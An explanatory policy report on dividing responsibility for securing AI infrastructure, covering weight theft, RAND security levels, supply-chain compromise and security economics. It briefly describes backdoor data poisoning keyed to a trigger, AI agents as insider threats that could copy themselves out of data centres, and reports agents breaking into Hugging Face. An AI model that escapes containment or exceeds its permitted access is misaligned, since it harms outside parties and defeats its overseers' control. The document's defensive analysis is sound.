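# Who should answer for the security of AI infrastructure: governments, companies and citizens

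## What AI infrastructure is, who attacks it and what accountability means

AI infrastructure is the equipment and people that companies rely on to build and run artificial intelligence models. It includes data centres, chips, power, networks and software, as well as the models themselves, which are stored as files on machines in the data centres. These parts rarely belong to a single owner. A leading AI company, meaning one that develops models at or near the limit of current capability, may own neither the building nor the chips on which its model runs. Who can protect each part depends on how ownership is divided, which is easiest to see by following one model from training to use.

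### One model, several owners

A model is a structure of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how a company makes one. Engineers start with weights that are often random. They run a huge collection of text through the model and keep adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. For a large model, this initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A second, much cheaper stage, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller set of examples to turn the result into something useful, such as a chatbot.

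At this stage, several parties already control the assets. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the AI company has less exclusive control over it than over its own code. The company owns the training code and the research methods behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely such methods are scattered across code, documents, messages between colleagues and researchers' memories. A designer such as Nvidia supplies the chips, which sit in a data centre that the AI company may own but often rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft. A utility delivers the electricity, and the data centre's operator runs the cooling and power distribution inside it.

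When training ends, the company has a file of weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reported that such files are terabytes in size and explained why attackers want them. Training a model from scratch takes money, data, chips and expertise, while someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal. The AI company normally holds the file, though it may be stored on a cloud provider's disks. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) reported that some developers also still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

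RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, public service over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. In the last setting, the customer also holds a copy, which the developer's own guards and passwords no longer protect. Most leading companies avoid this by keeping their models closed, so customers send requests to the model but never receive the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Rescorla wrote that, as of July 2026, all of the most capable models were closed.

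All of these settings have staff accounts. The AI company issues them to its researchers and engineers, the cloud provider to its technicians, and suppliers to their own staff. A thief with a working login may not need any sophisticated software. Some logins give access to much more than others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states.

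### What there is to protect

Security specialists sort harm to a system under three headings: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality fails when someone reads or copies information without permission. In AI, the obvious case is the theft of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The developer cannot take back a leaked copy. Whoever has it can run the model without supervision and, as Thiergart pointed out, remove the developer's safety training.

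A stolen research method is useless to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, whereas a stolen weights file works at once. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a good method improves every later model its new owner trains, and that some of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without stealing any files, by sending it questions in bulk and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

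Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without permission. For example, an attacker who controls some of the websites from which a company gathers training text can plant material that degrades the model or makes it behave dangerously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more targeted attack, in which the planted data train the model to leak company secrets when its input contains a particular trigger. Such a model could perform normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Tampering is even harder to detect because, as Rescorla stresses, even a model's designers cannot reliably predict how it will behave on new inputs, so odd behaviour alone does not prove tampering.

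Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A data centre that loses power or cooling stops working even if its servers are intact, and WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, warns that attackers may target the software that controls those supporting systems. Physical attacks can also make a system unavailable. After Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf in March 2026, the company could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of those sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

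These aims sometimes conflict. Keeping copies of a model's weights in many places protects a company against losing them in a fire, but it also gives thieves more places to steal them from. Under RAND's strictest benchmark, secrecy takes priority, and engineers may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

AI adds a fourth aim, containment, which means keeping a company's own AI agents inside the systems they have permission to use. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, read files or operate other software as well as write text. Thiergart argued that companies should treat such models as a new kind of insider threat, because a model might copy itself out of the data centre or seize computing resources it was not given. She also thought that no containment would hold a far more intelligent system indefinitely, but that it was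 useful because it would gain time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and Baeza Garcia reported on the alarm that followed in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (2026). Unlike a theft of weights, which harms the AI company first, a failure of containment may first harm someone outside the company, and the attack comes from the AI company itself.

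### Attackers and security levels

No company can defend against everyone equally, so calling a system "secure" means little without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level should stop.

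| Attacker class | A typical operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional training spends several days and up to $1,000. | SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using hacking infrastructure built earlier. | SL2: the system can likely thwart most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
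| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an employee abuses access to sensitive systems. | SL3: the system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with state powers such as the interception of communications. | SL4: the system can likely thwart most standard operations of this kind. |
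| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion. | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most of these operations. |

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled researchers. An insider has almost none of a syndicate's resources but already works inside the organization, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. In one alleged insider case, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, The Indian Express reports, but the charge has not been proven.

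An attacker at OC5, the top of the scale, has a hundred times the budget of one at OC4. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" stop, but SL5 only by what it can plausibly claim to stop. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. The more than thirty experts it interviewed broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 protections were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Given this disagreement, SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates.

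"Likely" also has to survive repetition. RAND reckons that the top states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Suppose that a system has a 95 per cent chance of stopping any one attempt, and that twenty attempts come, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any defence that faces a patient opponent.)

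RAND's scale covers only the theft of closed models' weights. It does not cover sabotage, so a company could meet every SL4 measure and still train on poisoned data or lose a data centre to a fire. It also excludes open-weight models, since there is no point in guarding weights the developer has already published. RAND said its lists of protections for each level were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

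Later work has extended the scale without closing these gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, applied it to research methods, again only for confidentiality. They gave methods separate levels because a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out an SL5 design for sites that run trained models, which aims to protect integrity as well as confidentiality. When a company states a level, people therefore still have to ask which asset and which kind of harm it covers.

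### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words loosely, and much of the argument over AI security depends on the differences between them. In one invented case, an AI company forgets to close a former engineer's account. A criminal group finds the password, logs in to the data centre that the company rents, and copies the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. Another gang then uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. The company's lapse is an ordinary one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords and former employees as openings that even amateurs could exploit.

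Responsibility is the duty to do something, in this case the AI company's duty to close old accounts. Accountability means having to explain to someone with power over you how you met that duty, and facing consequences if you did not. The company is accountable if a regulator can demand its account records and fine it for what they show, even if no thief ever found the password. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. The company is liable if a court can order it to compensate the hospital.

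Any of these can exist without the others. If a company publishes a security promise that nobody has the power to check, it has taken on a responsibility but is accountable to no one. A company that pays a regulator's fine has answered for its lapse, but the hospital may still get nothing, perhaps because it cannot prove which model the gang used.

Most firms decide for themselves how much security to buy, and RAND accepted that this is reasonable where a firm mainly risks its own money. It thought this changes when a theft from an AI company could harm the wider public, because one security team's eccentric judgement may then have consequences far beyond the company. Outsiders need some way to understand what protection the company's measures actually provide. The main difficulty, as RAND conceded, is that companies cannot responsibly publish some of the information they hold about their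 defences.

Any arrangement for securing AI infrastructure must therefore specify who has the duty to protect it, who has the means, who checks, and what follows a failure. In the invented case, the AI company had both the duty and the means to close the account, but duty and means can easily fall to different parties. If the thieves had walked into the building, the cloud provider's guards, and then the local police, would have had the means to stop them. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a commentary from a veteran of policing and national security, urges companies and police to settle before an emergency who can authorise emergency access to such a site and who knows which services depend on it.

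It is hard for outsiders to check how secure a company is. Thiergart told an audience in May 2025 that most leading companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, but this was her own estimate, because there was no public statement of their levels. After a failure, a court can make a company compensate the hospital but can't retrieve the weights from everyone who has copied them. Penalties in this field therefore have to work mostly in advance, by making companies more careful because they expect to answer for a lapse.

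## Principles for dividing responsibility

Five reasons are often given for placing a security duty on a particular company or government: it controls the system, can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, is strong enough to resist the attacker, profits from the activity, or has legal powers that others lack. For an ordinary lapse such as the engineer's forgotten account, nearly all of these reasons point to the same company. They point to different parties when a theft involves several firms and a foreign intelligence agency.

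### Five grounds for a duty

Control matters because a party that cannot change a system cannot secure it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, in which the companies warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply security controls that the developer of a closed model would otherwise provide. The reasoning is sound, but it also suits Microsoft, which sells security services, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, because it leaves the burden with their customers. Control also shows only who can act, so somebody still has to decide who pays and whether the controlling party's best efforts would be enough.

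Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A software supplier, for example, can check an update once, while a thousand customers would each have to check it again. This test is hard to apply when nobody knows what the precautions cost, which is common in security.

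Responsibility should depend partly on ability to resist the attacker, because a duty that nobody can fulfil provides no protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell their government how they protect training and weights. It says they may need help from intelligence and security agencies, especially at the top of RAND's security scale. If only current ability counted, a company could escape a duty by staying weak, so the principle has to cover what a party could reasonably become able to do.

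The argument from benefit is that it is unfair for a company to earn money from a risky activity while strangers absorb the damage, because the strangers are in effect subsidising it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that merely storing a powerful model can endanger the public, because someone may steal it. It compared AI developers with researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. But customers, chip makers and the state, through taxes, also benefit from AI, so by this argument they share the duty.

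Some protective measures require lawful authority that private parties lack. A company cannot tap a foreign agency's communications or arrest a thief. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) write that governments know how to vet people and, "on their good days", how to run complex counterintelligence investigations. The state also needs a legal basis to direct a private company's defences. For the United States, the essay finds one in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

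### A theft through a supplier's update

Suppose a small firm sells a program that monitors the temperature and workload of servers. An AI company runs it throughout the data centre it rents, including on the machines that hold its model weights. A foreign intelligence agency breaks into the supplier's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished product, and adds a few lines of code to the next update. The supplier signs the update with its cryptographic key. The AI company checks the signature, finds it genuine and installs the update. Over several weeks, the hidden code sends the weights out in small pieces.

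Signature checks are among the precautions that Microsoft and Nvidia recommend for downloaded models, but one would have passed here because the tampering came before the signing. The five grounds give different answers about who should have prevented the theft:

| Ground | Who has the duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The supplier and the AI company | The supplier ran the build system. The AI company decided where the program ran and what it could reach. |
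| Lowest cost of prevention | Probably the AI company | It could have kept the program off the machines that held the weights, or capped the data leaving them. |
| Ability to resist the attacker | A state | Neither firm is likely to stop a determined intelligence agency alone. |
| Benefit | The AI company first | It earns most from the model, while the supplier earns a licence fee. |
| Lawful authority | A state | Only a state may intercept the agency's messages or prosecute its officers. |

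The principles of control and ability conflict most sharply when an intelligence agency breaks into a small supplier's machines. Under the first principle, the supplier is answerable because it controls the machines. But a small firm cannot keep out such an attacker, and a court order to pay for the whole loss would bankrupt it without fully compensating anyone.

Calabresi's test is less settled than it looks in the table, because the answer depends on how the harm is defined. The AI company had the cheapest remedy if the harm is the theft of this one model, but the supplier did if the harm is poisoned updates in general, since a secure build system protects all its customers at once. A party with the ability to act may also lack the authority. A friendly intelligence agency, for example, might have had the skill to find the intruder but no legal power to search the supplier's computers.

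Much of the disagreement goes away if each ground is used to decide a different question. Control and cost are good guides to who must do the work, and benefit to who should pay for it. Ability and authority show when a state has to step in. In this case, the AI company had to limit what an outside program could reach, the supplier had to guard its build system, and the state had to warn both if it knew of the operation. A contract can shift costs between the two firms, but it cannot give either the powers of a state.

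### Why a firm left alone spends too little

Even a company that accepts its duty has to decide how much to spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the standard way to calculate the amount. Spending more on security lowers a firm's expected loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. The firm should choose the amount that minimizes the total of its security spending and its expected loss.

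Let z be spending in millions of dollars a year, S(z) the chance of theft at that level of spending, and L the loss from a theft, also in millions. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. One of their formulas with this property, filled in with invented numbers, is:

S(z) = 0.2 / (0.05z + 1)

With no spending, the chance of theft is 20 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent at $20 million and to 5 per cent at $60 million. The total cost is:

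z + 0.2L / (0.05z + 1)

The firm should keep spending until the last million saves exactly a million in expected loss. The rate at which spending reduces the expected loss is the slope of the second term, so at the best point:

0.01L / (0.05z + 1)² = 1

Taking the square root gives 0.05z + 1 = 0.1√L, and therefore:

z = 2√L − 20

A firm that would lose $2 billion from a theft (L = 2,000) spends about $69 million a year, which leaves a 4.5 per cent chance of theft. If the loss to society as a whole, including the firm, is $50 billion, the same formula gives spending of about $427 million a year and a 0.9 per cent chance of theft.

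Spending the extra $358 million would cut society's expected loss by about $1.8 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss by only about $72 million. A firm that stops at $69 million has calculated correctly, but has counted only the losses it will bear itself.

Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, under their formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. Security managers should apply this ceiling carefully, since it depends on whose loss they count. Here it would be about $147 million based on the firm's loss alone, but about $3.7 billion based on society's. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language account that Gordon and Loeb wrote with colleagues, describes an extension of the model that counts harm to outsiders. It also acknowledges that other researchers have found breach formulas for which the ceiling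 does not hold.

The inputs in the example don't come from a real company, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate the chances of an attack or of its success. Their S(z) is the chance that an attack succeeds if one occurs, so the example treats an attack as certain every year. They also left out catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. The model therefore fits a $50 billion loss poorly, and $427 million may be too low. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also suggests that the figure may be too low. When its model included an attacker who weighs costs and gains, the Gordon-Loeb figures were generally too small, and a defender could sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss.

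These doubts do not change the direction of the gap, because in Gordon and Loeb's model a larger loss always justifies at least as much spending. A firm's spending can still do the public little good, for instance if its defences merely send the thief to a competitor with a similar AI model. That is a reason to set a common minimum for all leading companies.

Against the most capable states, the problem may be that security spending does little to reduce the chance of theft. Suppose that each dollar is a hundred times less effective, so that 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.0005. The firm's $69 million now leaves a 19.3 per cent chance of theft, only slightly below the original 20. Its first million reduces its expected loss by only about $200,000, so it does best to spend nothing on defending against this attacker. Society would still gain about $5 million from that first million. But a law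 that forced the firm to spend $427 million would leave the chance of theft at about 16.5 per cent. Reducing it much further would take something that the firm cannot easily buy, such as a warning from an intelligence agency.

### The case for a shared duty

The argument that states must share the duty to protect advanced models runs as follows:

1. The theft of an advanced model can seriously harm people outside the company.
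2. The company bears only part of that harm, so it will buy too little protection.
3. Some attackers exceed the means of any company.
4. Companies will go on building such models, with the permission of their governments.
5. States should protect people from serious harm when they can and private parties cannot.

Therefore states must share the duty.

The claim about harm is based more on reasoning than on experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (The one or two cases RAND counted were leaks.) This is weak evidence of safety, since a victim may never notice that someone has copied a file. The report expects thieves to be dangerous because they would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026),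 a research agenda, adds that a theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage.

The company bears only part of the harm because courts cannot make it pay for everything. It cannot pay out more than it owns, and victims often cannot prove which model hurt them.

The claim that some attackers exceed any company's means has less independent support than it seems to. Zelikow and colleagues endorse it by quoting RAND's judgement on SL5, and one of the four, Jason Matheny, was head of RAND at the time. RAND's own experts disagreed about the upper levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and says that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect themselves alone. The argument about information is stronger than the one about resources, because a rich company can hire more engineers but cannot buy a state's secret knowledge of another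 state's plans.

The first two premises alone justify only rules that make companies spend more on security, which a government could pass without providing its own intelligence staff. The third premise calls for the state's own help, unless the model is not built at all. METR advises developers to avoid models that their safeguards cannot handle. The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise. A government that allows companies to build such models, and hopes to gain from them, cannot easily deny responsibility for protecting them.

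### Objections to sharing the duty

A good objection to general subsidies for security is that they give companies less reason to pay for it themselves. In the worked example, the firm can afford the $427 million as long as its spending still lowers the risk, and the public has no reason to pay it. The state should supply only what the firm cannot buy, and charge for it where possible. A company that expects a rescue may still quietly skimp on security, but the state can reduce this problem by making help conditional on evidence that the company has done its part.

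Others fear that state involvement will concentrate power. Zelikow and colleagues lend support to this fear by reading the Defense Production Act as letting a US president compel firms to join a partnership, claim chips and electricity for it, and obtain information about what any company is doing. They advise against relying too heavily on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", and they would keep the body that assesses threats separate from the industry's regulators. That separation helps, but in the United States one president could still direct both. The objection is much weaker against narrow tasks such as warning a company about a poisoned update, because the warning gives the agency no control over the company's models.

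Strict security also slows research, including research on making AI safe. Safety researchers need to experiment on the newest models, but strong protection gives fewer of them access, makes them wait longer for approval, and limits the data that can leave the isolated network. A company should not hide these effects. It can reduce them by reserving the strictest rules for its most dangerous models and letting researchers use weaker models more freely. Governments could help by building secure places to work. In late 2024, Zelikow and colleagues reported US plans to expand secure computing at two national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore. Weak security also harms safety, since someone who steals a model has little reason to finish the developer's safety work.

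A more recent objection is that theft hardly matters if anyone can soon download a similar model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September estimate by Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, that the general gap was just over four months.

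If these estimates are right, guarding a model well protects the public from a capability for only a few months. Those months are still useful because software makers can find and repair flaws before every criminal has the same tool. A secret theft would take that time away without warning. In the worked example, even if open-weight models cut society's loss from $50 billion to $10 billion, the best level of spending falls from $427 million to $180 million, which is still more than two and a half times what the firm would choose.

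The last objection is that better security could make the world more dangerous. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a vastly superior model could dominate the rest, so everyone would race to be first. Each improvement in security might therefore encourage racing.

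The post's author saw a difficulty with this, since poor security had plainly not stopped the race. Investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, even though state agencies could almost certainly steal its models. The author also leaves misuse aside, and admits that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. *AI Security Priorities* argues that theft may even intensify a race by helping a rival catch up with the leader.

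The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a giant company can afford a security bill of several hundred million dollars a year that would put a newcomer out of business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are sincere, but that the leading companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Lawmakers can reduce the risk to newcomers by tying the heaviest duties to the most dangerous models, so that a small company with a modest model is exempt.

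Leading companies want relief from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes granting it to those that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Smaller firms would then have good models to build on, while the newest models stayed closed.

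### Published proposals and their authors' interests

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from 2026, gives separate tasks to four groups. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses. Security companies should test defences continuously and share what they learn about threats. Governments should fund and coordinate defence, and "impose costs on attackers". Leading AI companies should offer defenders money, training, practical help and access to their models, and make sure people can trace what AI agents do.

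The letter is about protecting hospitals, water systems and other services from attacks that use AI, so it is not a full plan for securing AI companies. Even so, its list for AI companies includes no specific duty to guard their own model weights, only the general duties it gives every organisation. OpenAI also sells the kind of product that the letter urges governments to fund and defenders to adopt, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

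Zelikow and colleagues would instead give private companies most of the technical work, because they see no prospect of governments matching the companies' money and staff. Governments would assess the gravest threats, share intelligence and help to defend data centres. Companies would get long contracts and faster building permits, and governments would get access to the best models. Companies that received special support could not use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Co-author Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and the group showed drafts to officials and leading AI companies. Citizens appear mostly as an anxious public to whom the evaluators must explain their judgements.

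*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) puts more weight on checking. Government agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. The document is a political appeal to Americans, so it may overstate the companies' failings. But it is much clearer than OpenAI's letter about who would check the companies' work. In the supplier case, OpenAI's letter would have called for the AI company to raise its standards for the software it buys. An examiner inside the company could have asked why a temperature-measuring program could reach the weights.

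## How the work of protection divides among companies

The AI company that installed the poisoned update trusted its supplier's signature because it could not inspect the machines where the supplier built its software. Every firm that helps run an advanced model likewise depends on work it cannot inspect.

### What each firm can secure and see

| Firm | What it alone can secure | What it can see | What it must take on trust |
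|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Which of its staff and programs can reach the weights | Its own code, logins and customers' requests | That the rented machines and chips work as their makers claim |
| Cloud provider | The software that keeps one customer's work apart from another's | Activity on its machines, across many customers | That customers choose sensible access rules |
| Data-centre operator | Doors, guards, power and cooling | Who enters and what equipment arrives | That tenants' staff and deliveries are genuine |
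| Chip maker | Protections built into the chip and the software that starts it | Its own designs and tests | The factories and smaller suppliers that make the parts |
| Software supplier | Its build system and updates | Its own code, but often little of where customers run it | Free, publicly available code written by strangers |
| Outside tester | Nothing, since it can only find and report weaknesses | Whatever the developer shows it | That the system it tested is the one in daily use |

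The chip maker has unusual power over everyone else's security. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the top security level, warns that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other defence. Customers can test a sample of the chips they buy, but they can't add a protection that the designer left out.

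An outside tester depends heavily on its client's willingness to grant access, because it would learn much less with only a public login. RAND's benchmark for SL3 therefore calls for a well-funded external team that can read the system's design and code and can test what a dishonest employee could do.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that a company with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it, and that moving to the cloud shifts some of those duties to the provider. How many depends on what the company rents. A customer that rents bare machines still looks after the operating system, its programs and its data, while one that rents a finished program, such as an email service, looks after little more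 than its data and its users' accounts.

An AI developer that trains models on rented chips usually rents little more than the bare machines. The developer is responsible for protecting the model weights, while the provider protects the hardware and keeps customers' systems separate. This division works well for assigning responsibility in ordinary cases, including the engineer's forgotten account.

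The model works less well when the customer cannot check the provider's part of the work. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would list critical flaws in the public catalogue, but this leaves out less severe flaws, and deciding which flaws are critical takes judgement. A flaw missing from that catalogue can't appear on the US government's list of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit.

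A provider should tell an AI developer about a flaw even if the developer has nothing to fix. If the flaw exposed the developer's weights for six months, the developer needs to search its records for signs that someone copied them, and it won't know to look unless the provider tells it.

Some flaws also affect several companies at once. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found one in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that many clouds use. It let a program break out of the container meant to separate it from others on the same machine, which exposed customers of every cloud that used the toolkit. The Atlantic Council notes that nobody has the job of checking whether a flaw found in one cloud exists in the others.

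Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, names CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius as newer providers that rent out computing power mainly for AI and have yet to build long security records. She also suggests that a chip shortage could lead customers to overlook security to get computing power quickly. The concern is plausible, but a short record does not show that a provider is insecure. Brackett also wrote the Atlantic Council's 2026 analysis, so the two sources are not independent.

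The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to update the shared responsibility model. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model provider. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In one example, a chatbot leaks personal data after someone types instructions that override its safeguards. The model provider answers for the model's weakness to such instructions, the cloud provider for containing the damage, the application's developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could use.

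The framework is an improvement on four companies blaming one another, but it is mostly for organisations that buy and use AI. The duties it lists for a model provider include secure training, testing, documentation and disclosure of flaws, but not guarding the weights against theft. The one-party rule is also hard to apply to theft, because a thief can often get in through any of several components.

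### How a company guards a file of weights

Protecting a model's weights starts with keeping fewer copies of them, which RAND treats as a condition for many other measures. A company has to find every copy, delete those it doesn't need, and move the rest to a few machines that it watches closely.

The company then limits what people can do with the remaining copies of the weights. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model, but hardly any need to read the whole weights file. The company can therefore put a small program between the researchers and the file. The program passes on questions and answers, and blocks attempts to copy the file.

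The number of people with access still matters. Suppose a spy has a 1 in 200 chance each year of bribing, blackmailing or tricking any given employee, independently of the others. If 200 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that the spy succeeds with at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only 20 can, it is about 10 per cent.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's consent. The company can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person holds enough of it to unlock the file. The spy now needs two employees, and the chance of getting them falls to about 26 per cent in the group of 200 and to less than half a per cent in the group of 20. Two-person approval is therefore worth far more once the company has shortened the list. (The figures are invented, and they flatter the defence, because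 a spy who has recruited one employee can use that person to find the next.)

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

A limit on outgoing data is useful because the file is so large. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If a hardware device caps the flow at one megabyte a second, the same theft takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The cap still lets through roughly 170,000 English words a second, more than any research team can read.

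A popular public service must send much more data. Sending ten words a second to each of a million people takes about 60 megabytes a second, and a thief who controlled that whole channel could take the file in about nine hours. This helps to explain why RAND's experts also split over output limits. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and harmful. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their version assumes a model much larger than the output it needs to send.

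Staff vetting, supplier checks and physical barriers deal with attackers who get around these controls. RAND warns that extra spending on one route does not make up for a gap in another. Its benchmarks therefore tighten everything together:

| Protection | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | On servers only, never on staff laptops | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network, except for models serving customers |
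| Access | Login with a physical security key | A copy-resistant interface and approval by several people | Specialised hardware at every external connection | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Staff | Regular security training | A programme to detect insiders | Occasional integrity tests, and vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
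| Suppliers | A review of each supplier's security | Suppliers about as secure as the company itself | Audits of hardware, and a strict list of permitted programs | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Buildings | Guards and a visitor log | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | No personal devices near the machines | Rigorous inspection of all devices |
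| Independent layers of defence | None specified | Two | Four | Eight |

The largest practical change comes at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and calls for specialised hardware instead. It also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Nearly all the experts considered this an important next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

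The supplier's poisoned update shows why the layers have to be independent. A list of permitted programs would not have stopped the update, because the program was on it. The company would have needed a separate layer, such as the cap on outgoing data, to slow the theft enough for someone to notice.

### A draft standard for the highest level

Benchmarks give a company a rough target, but engineers need more exact instructions. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded a year earlier, whose technical group includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The standard's acknowledgements list senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a disclaimer that being named does not imply endorsement.

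The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions or fills in its blanks. For instance, NIST tells organisations to require two people for any action they consider sensitive. The overlay emphasises actions involving the most capable models and their encryption keys, and when an action involves model weights, it requires one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

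The draft contains 43 controls and enhancements from ten of NIST's control families. Eleven concern networks and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. Five deal with buying and developing systems, five with the integrity of software and data, four with access, three with buildings and three with personnel. The other three cover permitted software, the identity of devices, and insider threats. The set is far from complete because version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are to build on the controls the US Defense Department already uses for secret information.

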